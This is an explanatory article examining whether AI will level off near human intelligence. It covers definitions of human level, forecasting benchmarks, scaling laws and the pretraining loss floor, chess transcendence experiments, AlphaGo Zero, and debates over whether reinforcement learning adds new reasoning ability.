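# Will AI Level Off Near Human Intelligence, and Why Is Its Future Level Hard to Forecast?

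## What "human level" means and what the convergence claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people use intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. The best-known systems today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, which raises the question of whether they will surpass human intelligence. The convergence claim is that AI capabilities will approach human intelligence and level off there.

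Arguments over the claim often confuse the separate questions of whether AI can exceed humans, at which tasks, and when. For example, someone may be sure that machines can outdo people at everything without knowing whether that will take five years or fifty.

### Three versions of the claim

The hard-ceiling version is that AI can never exceed humans. This is false for single tasks, since a pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, so its defenders must mean something broader, such as general reasoning or the discovery of new knowledge. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) lists several proposed limits, including the idea that a language model can only produce output less intelligent than its training data. Carlini, a computer scientist, contrasts these limits with the physical laws that prevent a tower or hot-air balloon from reaching the Moon.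 No known law limits language models in this way, and people are only drawing lines that they expect models not to cross. Carlini still expected something fundamental to get in the way eventually, but admitted to having no idea what it would be.

A gradual levelling off is a claim about the shape of progress. The curve that describes it has an asymptote, a value that it approaches ever more closely without reaching:

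C(t) = L − (L − C₀) · 2^(−t/h)

Here C(t) is capability at time t, C₀ is the starting level, L is the limit and h is the time in which the remaining gap halves. If capability starts at 20, the limit is 100 and the gap halves every two years, capability reaches 60 after two years, 80 after four, 90 after six and 95 after eight. Someone watching only the first two years would see very fast progress and no hint of a limit. The formula does not set L at human level. Most technologies level off somewhere, but anyone who expects AI to level off near human level needs a separate reason for putting the limit there.

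François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, has offered one. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion (2026), Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet grants that clever individuals fall a little short of the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of those from external tools. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a 2019 passage in which Chollet wrote that nothing obliges us to treat the efficiency of human thinking as a maximum. The two statements are compatible if the bound lies slightly above human level, but the ball analogy gives no evidence that the bound is that close.

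Smith had suggested a similar idea about individual tasks a year earlier. Smith wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to get lunch. Perhaps there is a lot of room to improve on good human mathematics but little room to improve on good human judgement about lunch.

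The weakest version is the soft ceiling, in which AI can pass human level but progress beyond it is much slower or costlier than progress up to it. For example, each tenfold increase in computing power might add ten points to a system's score until it matches the best human experts, and one point after that. A single superhuman result in general reasoning would refute the hard ceiling but not the soft one. Testing a soft ceiling requires comparing the pace of progress before and after AI passes human level, which takes years of data on both sides.

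### Human by which standard

All three versions refer to "human level", which has no meaning until someone specifies which humans. Forecasting world events is a good example because skill at it has no absolute scale, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). A perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise shows no skill. We can only rank forecasters against each other and against groups whose ability we roughly know.

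The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test of this kind, ForecastBench. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The median forecast of the public had dropped to 22nd on the leaderboard, from second a year before. The best AI was therefore above human level if the standard is the general public, but below it if the standard is the best forecasters.

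By July 2026 the experts had lost their lead too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters' scores came from a single round in 2024, so the models had only caught up with their performance in that round. On the forecasting site Metaculus, by Alexander's reading, AI in May 2026 was approaching the combined prediction of all the site's users but was still far from its professional forecasters.

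Some human benchmarks are higher than the median superforecaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Parity with the median superforecaster does not refute that prediction. An intelligence agency, with thousands of analysts, private information and its own software, would presumably be harder still to beat.

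*Human* is an ill-defined standard for judging machines, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose comparing machines with the whole world population instead. A task's difficulty on their scale is L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all living people who would succeed at it. With B set to 10, one person in ten can do a level-1 task and one in a thousand can do a level-3 task. The scale is attractive, but its weakness is that nobody has tested the world population, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from existing samples, such as international school tests.

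*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plainer measure. People and machines would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the score would be the percentage of people the machine beats. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Tools still complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole AI system, including its built-in software, but they concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

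### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is a system far better than humans at virtually all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AGI in this sense but sets an unusually high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform large collectives of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. In the report's example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

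The comparison uses human performance in 2010 because, as Genewein and colleagues remark, people can do more with better textbooks, instruments and software. In the extreme case, without a fixed date, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one first and letting it do the task.

The distance between the median person and ten thousand coordinated experts is enormous, and a system could level off anywhere along it. A system that stopped at the level of the best expert in every field would fit one reading of the convergence claim. Genewein and colleagues would also call it, arguably, a form of superintelligence.

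Other writers use AGI differently, which matters when they forecast its arrival. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Yampolskiy denies that humans are general at all. He argues that an AI with human limits would fail to multiply 317 by 913 in its head, while a truly general one could learn things that no human can. He therefore uses AGI and superintelligence to mean the same thing, which makes "human-level AGI" nearly a contradiction.

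### The uneven profile

Even against a fixed standard, a current AI system rarely has a single level. It is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". As an example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks while scores on software tasks rise sharply.

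Burnell and colleagues deal with this by replacing the single score with a profile, which gives a percentile for each of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. A hypothetical system might beat 99% of people on eight of the faculties and 20% of people on the other two. Its average percentile would be 83, well above the median person. It would also reach the median on most faculties, so it would arguably count as an AGI in the sense of Genewein and colleagues. Yet Burnell and colleagues consider a score below the median on any faculty a significant weakness, likely to make the system struggle in at least some real settings. Reasonable people who agree on every measurement could therefore still disagree about whether the system has reached human level.

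The convergence claim has the same problem. AI could level off near human ability in one faculty and far exceed it in another, so "AI has levelled off" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the faculty. Calling AI's abilities "uneven" is also somewhat parochial, because measuring them against human scores makes the human profile look even by construction. Dolgikh (2024) makes a related objection to the human scale in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, arguing that a shared origin does not guarantee that machine intelligence will develop along human lines, and that the two may diverge.

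### How developers make a model

Some of the unevenness goes back to training. A language model is a neural network, a long series of mathematical operations arranged in layers, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Development starts with pretraining. As Melanie Mitchell describes it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing, and has to guess that word. It does so by giving a probability to every candidate. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the guess was:

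loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. If p was 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p was 0.01 it is 4.6. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the exercise across a very large body of mostly human writing. The target throughout is what a person wrote next, and that is where the intuition behind the convergence claim comes from.

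Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward results instead of giving examples to copy. According to Carlini, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1 by taking a pretrained model, asking it to solve hard problems, and training it to do more of whatever it did when its answers were right and less of whatever it did when they were wrong. This method requires a way to check answers but no human solutions to imitate, so it suits verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can check quickly and reliably, such as proofs or programs that come with tests.

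Both stages use compute, the field's word for processing power and the calculations done with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in pretraining, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from the training that follows and from extra compute used while the model is answering. An argument that AI will level off near human level only because it imitates human text therefore applies to a shrinking part of the process.

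Developers and outsiders track the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule often includes a human standard, which can change. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar games, divides the number of actions a person needs by the number a model needs, then squares the result. The Decoder reported that at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the person was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) later announced a switch to the median player on each level. Suppose a model takes 200 actions on a level where the second-best player took 100 and the median player took 150. The switch raises the model's score on that level from 25% to 56% without any improvement in the model.

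### What a forecast contains

A forecast of AI's future level needs a probability, a date or range of dates, and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. A timeline is a forecast that gives a probability for each year. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060 has a median of 2035, but also gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive after 2060 or never. In March 2025, Carlini thought that AGI was possible within three years and that a plateau was possible for the next five, a range so wide that a median would have left out nearly all of it.

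On ForecastBench in October 2025, the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points, and models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate the gap would close in about a year and a quarter, so the Forecasting Research Institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It reported parity in July 2026, within that interval and slightly earlier than its central estimate. But if parity means matching superforecasters as they are now, as Good Judgment argues, the forecast has not yet come true.

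### Who expects what

People who expect a ceiling have different ones in mind. Many argue that a model trained on human text can become as good as the people who wrote it, but no better. Chollet's bound would apply to any intelligence, however it learned. Narayanan and Kapoor point to "irreducible error", the part of a mistake that comes from randomness in the event itself, and think that trained people in many fields are already close to that limit. Past predictions of a plateau have a poor record. In 2022 critics said that deep learning, the technique behind these models, was reaching diminishing returns, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that progress has overtaken each predicted plateau so far, though it allows that one could still come. This record is strong evidence against the particular obstacles people named, but weaker evidence against an obstacle nobody has thought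 of.

On the other side, Genewein and colleagues think that AI will probably not level off around human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. Computers can copy a trained system perfectly, run it faster and let the copies share what they learn, so a million copies could outperform any person even if no single copy were cleverer than a human. Smith, who is more sceptical, similarly argues that if individual intelligence does level off near ours, running more of it in parallel could still bring huge gains in productivity. The website If Anyone Builds It argues more directly that AI could pass humans, in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* Like its programmers, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue considered how a game might unfold, but it did so far more quickly and accurately, and it played much better than any of them. An AI might learn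 general reasoning skills from people and then outdo them in the same way.

A third group thinks that the level of AI matters less than how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI with electricity and the internet. The position does not assume a ceiling on capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to "continue improving quickly", but unevenly, with a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

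## Learning from human examples

The strongest argument that AI will converge on human ability is based on pretraining. A model's loss rises when its probabilities differ from how people write, so a model that matched human writing exactly would have the lowest possible loss. It would show human insight and make human mistakes, each as often as people do. More parameters and data can bring a model closer to this match but not past it, because any deviation would raise the loss. On this argument, a model that learns from human text should approach human ability and then stop improving.

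In *On the limits of large language models*, Stal, a software architect at Siemens, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same training goal. Stal thinks that predicting the next word teaches a model statistical correlations instead of causes, so bigger models get better at matching patterns without reaching general intelligence. That would put the limit below human level. This view is hard to test unless it comes with a list of tasks that larger models will fail, because sophisticated pattern matching and real understanding can lead to the same answers.

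### The scaling formula

Researchers describe how the loss falls with a scaling formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, a and b are positive constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. As N and D grow, A/N^a and B/D^b shrink towards zero, so L approaches the floor, E.

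In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted the formula while developing a model called Chinchilla. They found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

A model ten times the size would cut the 0.083 to 0.038, and another tenfold increase would cut it to 0.017. The curve levels off at a value determined by human text.

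The loss also measures compression, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. A program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in fewer bits, and the better the predictions, the smaller the file. E corresponds to the smallest average file size any model could achieve.

People read E as human level because a model whose loss fell to E would produce text that no judge could tell from a person's, so the gap between a model's loss and E looks like its distance from human level. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* turns this idea into a forecast. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Suppose the judge knows the statistics of human writing perfectly and wants odds of 20 to 1 before deciding. Each token adds evidence equal, on average, to the gap between the model's loss and E. With Chinchilla's gap of about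 0.25, the judge needs roughly ln 20 / 0.25 = 12 tokens. Halving the gap doubles that to 24. The essay treats peer review of scientific papers as a demanding Turing test, and calculates that a scaled-up GPT able to pass it would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

But a Turing test measures how closely a machine resembles a human. A machine that wrote far better papers than any scientist would fail it too, since a good judge would notice the difference.

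### What the floor measures

E is the unpredictability of the text. If a story includes the result of a fair coin toss, even a perfect predictor can do no better than give heads and tails 50% each. Its loss on that word is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and more intelligence would not lower it. A character's surname and a writer's choice between "big" and "large" are also partly unpredictable. E is the average of all this remaining uncertainty, so we can't tell from it how able the writers were.

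People do not reach the floor themselves. One estimate put human perplexity at 12 and that of GPT-3, a 2020 model, at 20.5, suggesting that people were much better predictors. (Perplexity is e^L, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as unsure.) The estimate was shaky because it came from people's ratings of how human various sentences looked, extrapolated far beyond the weak models used to fit the curve. When experimenters had people guess the next token directly, even the smallest version of GPT-2 beat them, although it wrote much worse than a person. Language models therefore passed human level at prediction years ago, but the loss does not measure the quality of their writing.

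Predicting a text can also take far more ability than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor the number, which is so hard that much of modern encryption has relied on it. The internet also contains many games between chess programs, and predicting their moves very well requires playing about as well as the programs do. The perfect predictor in the argument for convergence would therefore be superhuman, even though its writing would look human. No real model will get that far, and nobody expects pretraining to produce a fast way of factoring. The examples only show that a model that reached the floor would not be limited to human ability.

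Recent models offer a more practical reason to doubt that E is human level. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining is the main source of a model's intelligence and that other methods mostly harness it. The post gives OpenAI's own losses, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses come from a different body of text than Chinchilla's, so they cannot be compared with 1.69. OpenAI expects its losses to fall to between 0.68 and 0.7, so the model at 0.76 was still above the floor. If the floor were human level, that model would have been producing groundbreaking mathematics before it reached human level.

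Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning may deserve much of the credit for those breakthroughs, and that pretraining loss does not measure its effect. This is another reason not to infer a model's ability from that loss.

### What a model gains from many writers

A model learns from millions of people who disagree with each other. Suppose many people answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. On eight of the questions, 60% of people are right, and on the other two, only 30% are. The average person gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.4 questions right, or 54%.

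A perfectly trained model would learn these percentages. If it then picked each answer as often as people do, it would also score 54%. If it instead always gave the most common answer, it would get the eight questions right and the other two wrong, scoring 80%.

The model's loss would be about 0.66 per question either way, because loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns. Choosing an answer from those probabilities is a separate step, so a model with the lowest possible loss can score either 54% or 80%, depending on how someone makes that choice.

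This process amplifies errors that most people share. The average writer scored 30% on the two misleading questions, but the model that follows the majority scored zero. More text from the same people would only increase its confidence in the wrong answers. The model's overall score of 80% is also less impressive compared with a specialist who would have scored 90%.

### The chess experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chess in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the best of the people who produced its data, which is harder than beating the average.

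The researchers took their games from Lichess, a free chess website whose database for January to October 2023 held about a billion games. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It never received the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

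The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses among a model's options. In language models, the usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If two moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, setting τ to 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%, and setting it to 0.1 makes them 98% and 2%. When τ is close to zero, the program nearly always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted.

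At a temperature of 0.001, the model that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that had learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues had proved that a model at this temperature cannot surpass its best expert if every expert answers every kind of question equally often, because a model that copies the experts' mix of answers gets the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best score.

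Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a decisive moment. If the players make different blunders, a good move still wins the vote.

The third model, which had learned from players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that this group's moves varied less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. A vote among good players cannot remove mistakes that they share.

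These results offer limited support for convergence. Two models with different training data reached about the same rating, and a third that learned from players at that rating did not surpass it. But a rating of 1500 belongs to an ordinary amateur, so the models did not reach the limit of human chess. They may have been limited by what these players had in common, or by being small and playing without a board. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

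### Choosing and combining experts

A year later, some of the same researchers extended this work in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it, so that no model could have already been trained on the facts. They then examined three ways a model might outperform its sources.

The simplest was the majority vote from the chess experiment, called skill denoising. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others. A model that learned from 100 experts got more than 80% of the facts right, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the false answers varied.

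Real mistakes are often less scattered, since people who know little about a subject tend to share the same misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write more about what they know, an effect that Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. In the earlier example, 30% of people answer the two misleading questions correctly. If those people write about the subject three times as often as everyone else, they produce 90 right answers for every 70 wrong ones. The right answer is then the most common one in the text, and the model scores 100% on the ten questions. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet models came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and those experts wrote mostly about their own subjects.

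Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know who founded a town and another where the founder was born, and the model must work out where the town's founder was born. Skill generalization worked much less well. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%. Its score rose above 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, but each step then required only what some expert already knew.

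Skill selection alone could give a system the best answer that anyone has written down on every subject. Such a system would be far more capable than any one person, but no better than the best expert in each field. To surpass those experts, a model needs something more like skill generalization, for which the evidence is weaker, or what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which their framework does not cover. For example, a model trained on text from 1800 could not have learned about radioactivity by following the majority or choosing the best expert, because nobody knew about it yet.

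An imitator could also surpass people without having better ideas than theirs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that it could combine more knowledge than any one person has, write its own software tools and search through far more possibilities, as the Go program AlphaGo did. They also think that running many copies, an advantage Genewein and colleagues stress too, may be enough on its own to take an imitator past human capabilities. This seems right if the comparison is with a single person. It is less obvious if the comparison is with a large organisation, which already has many members, specialists and tools, although its people coordinate slowly.

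### Copying skills and discovering them

None of this rules out a soft ceiling. A common argument for one is that copying a skill is much easier than discovering it. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but inventing it took some of the best mathematicians in history. Human writing is a condensed record of what people found out by observing the world, trying things and failing, and a model can learn from it while repeating almost none of that work. Once the model has absorbed what people know, it has to learn from the world directly, which takes far more data and effort for each new piece of knowledge. Progress would therefore be quick up to human level and slow afterwards.

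Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, answered a version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. A model that understood how these vary from person to person could extrapolate. If asked what a person of great insight and ability would do, it could give a good answer even if no such person had ever existed.

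Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, and Sutskever replied that it would come from the data of ordinary people. That is possible, but Sutskever claimed only that this extrapolation would work to a decent degree, which leaves open how far it can go. One could test it on chess by labelling each game with the players' ratings, training a model on games between players rated below 1500, and asking it for the moves of a player rated 2000. This might work if strong players mostly do what weaker ones do with fewer slips. If they use ideas that never occur in the weaker players' games, the model would have to invent those ideas, and pretraining would give it no way to check whether they were good.

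The reply also leaves out cost, which is central to the argument for a soft ceiling. A better answer is that many copies of a model as good as an excellent researcher could share the work of discovery. Defenders of the soft ceiling respond that running so many copies would be expensive and that experiments may be the bottleneck. Both points are reasonable, but how much they matter depends on the field. Extra copies would help more in mathematics, where they could work on many proofs at once, than in biology, where they would still have to wait for cells to grow.

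### The supply of human text

Imitation is also limited by how much people have written. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If developers split each increase evenly between larger models and more text, they need twice as much text every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. If training sets doubled every year from the 1.4 trillion tokens used for Chinchilla in 2022, they would reach 300 trillion around 2030.

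If text ran out, D would stop growing and the loss would stay at least B/D^b above the floor. With Chinchilla's constants, that term is 0.036 for 300 trillion tokens, down from 0.163 for the amount of text Chinchilla had. The lower figure is an extrapolation to about 200 times as much text, and small differences in loss can matter. The difference between GPT-3.5 and the model behind OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs was only about 0.23 on the company's own scale. The point where the text runs out depends on how much people have written and has no particular connection to how intelligent they are.

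The losses of OpenAI's models do not so far show a shortage of text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped sharply in the models that followed. If a lack of text had caused the long flat stretch, we would expect it to have continued. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the losses. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

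Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. A model that learned mainly this way would no longer be imitating people, so the floor for human text would not apply to it. It would still face the difficulty of making discoveries described in the soft-ceiling argument.

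## Learning from results instead of examples

A system can improve without human examples if something can score its attempts. The system repeatedly tries the task, a checker scores each result, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People choose the task and the checker, but nobody has to know how to do the task well. This training also has no floor like E, the point at which a system trained to imitate people matches human behaviour perfectly and has nothing left to learn. The system can keep improving as long as some of its attempts score better than others.

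### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the new program started with only the rules.

Its neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to try out 1,600 lines of play. This took about 0.4 seconds and usually led to a better move than the network's own first choice. The program played both sides of each game in this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then changed the network's parameters to reduce

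loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty for large parameters. Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, p is the probability from the network and π is the probability from the search. Reducing the first term makes the network better at judging positions. Reducing the second brings its immediate choices closer to the ones it reaches after searching. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network something better to learn from.

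Silver and colleagues measured the result in Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of their games. They used matches against people to tie the scale to human play.

| Program | Elo rating | Record against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 |
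| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | None, but beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The first version of AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and its learning curve was smooth, with no plateau in the human range. A larger version trained for 40 days. It passed AlphaGo Lee in about three days and drew level with AlphaGo Master after about 21, but gained only 327 more Elo points in the remaining 19. That slowdown could be evidence of a soft ceiling. Still, in the few weeks of computing after it passed AlphaGo Lee, the larger version built a lead of 1,446 points, which makes it the favourite by odds of thousands to one.

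The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves with 54% accuracy, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, that the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

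Go is unusually well suited to this method because a computer can play millions of games quickly, both players see the whole board, and the winner is clear.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

Language models cannot start from random behaviour as AlphaGo Zero did. When two random players play Go, one of them always wins, but a random string of words almost never solves a mathematics problem, so there would be nothing to reward. Pretraining makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

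In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. An answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

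DeepSeek's R1 also earned a reward for using the required format, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). Nobody graded its reasoning, so the model could reach the answer in any way that worked. It developed habits such as checking its own results.

Learning from results provides little information per attempt. In pretraining, every token of text provides a correction. A yes-or-no reward provides at most one bit for a whole solution, which may be thousands of tokens long. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. This supports the argument that discovering a skill takes much more computation than copying it. Cheap computing can make up for some of the difference by making many attempts affordable.

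### Searching for an answer

Extra computing also helps after training. When AlphaGo Zero's final network played its first choice without any search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's and about the level of a strong professional. Five seconds of search per move raised its rating to 5,185, far above any person's.

A language model can do something similar by reasoning at length before it answers, or by writing many solutions and having a program pick one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes two ways to pick: taking the most common final answer, or having a checker score each solution. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. If one is, a reliable checker would find it. Taking the most common answer would probably fail, because any wrong answer that came up in 20% of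 attempts would beat the right one.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data limits what AI can do and that learning from experience removes that limit. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They accept that AI can reproduce many human abilities competently through imitation. But human data cannot contain theorems, technologies or scientific results that nobody has found yet, and an AI that learns to reason from people may pick up their mistakes. An AI trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

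Unlike a fixed body of text, experience also becomes more useful as the system improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, generated 100 million more, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton's argument about discoveries depends on whether reinforcement learning produces abilities that the model did not already have, and researchers disagree about this. The argument does not depend on their separate claim that progress from human data alone was slowing.

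### New ability or better reliability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly does not increase language models' capacity to reason. They relied on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 shows how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is closer to showing how many it can solve at all.

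Suppose a test has ten problems and the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of them in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, the model solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 has risen to 54%, but pass@256 has dropped to 60%. The base model scores higher when both models get nine or more attempts at each problem.

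Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models' correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on a mathematics test and found valid reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of them. The base models were also already quite likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems the small model could solve.

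If this is right in general, reinforcement learning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Human text might then still limit what AI can do, and the convergence claim could still be right.

Some later experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of training and right afterwards. The model could already solve all 29 before the training when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training, however, modestly improved reasoning.

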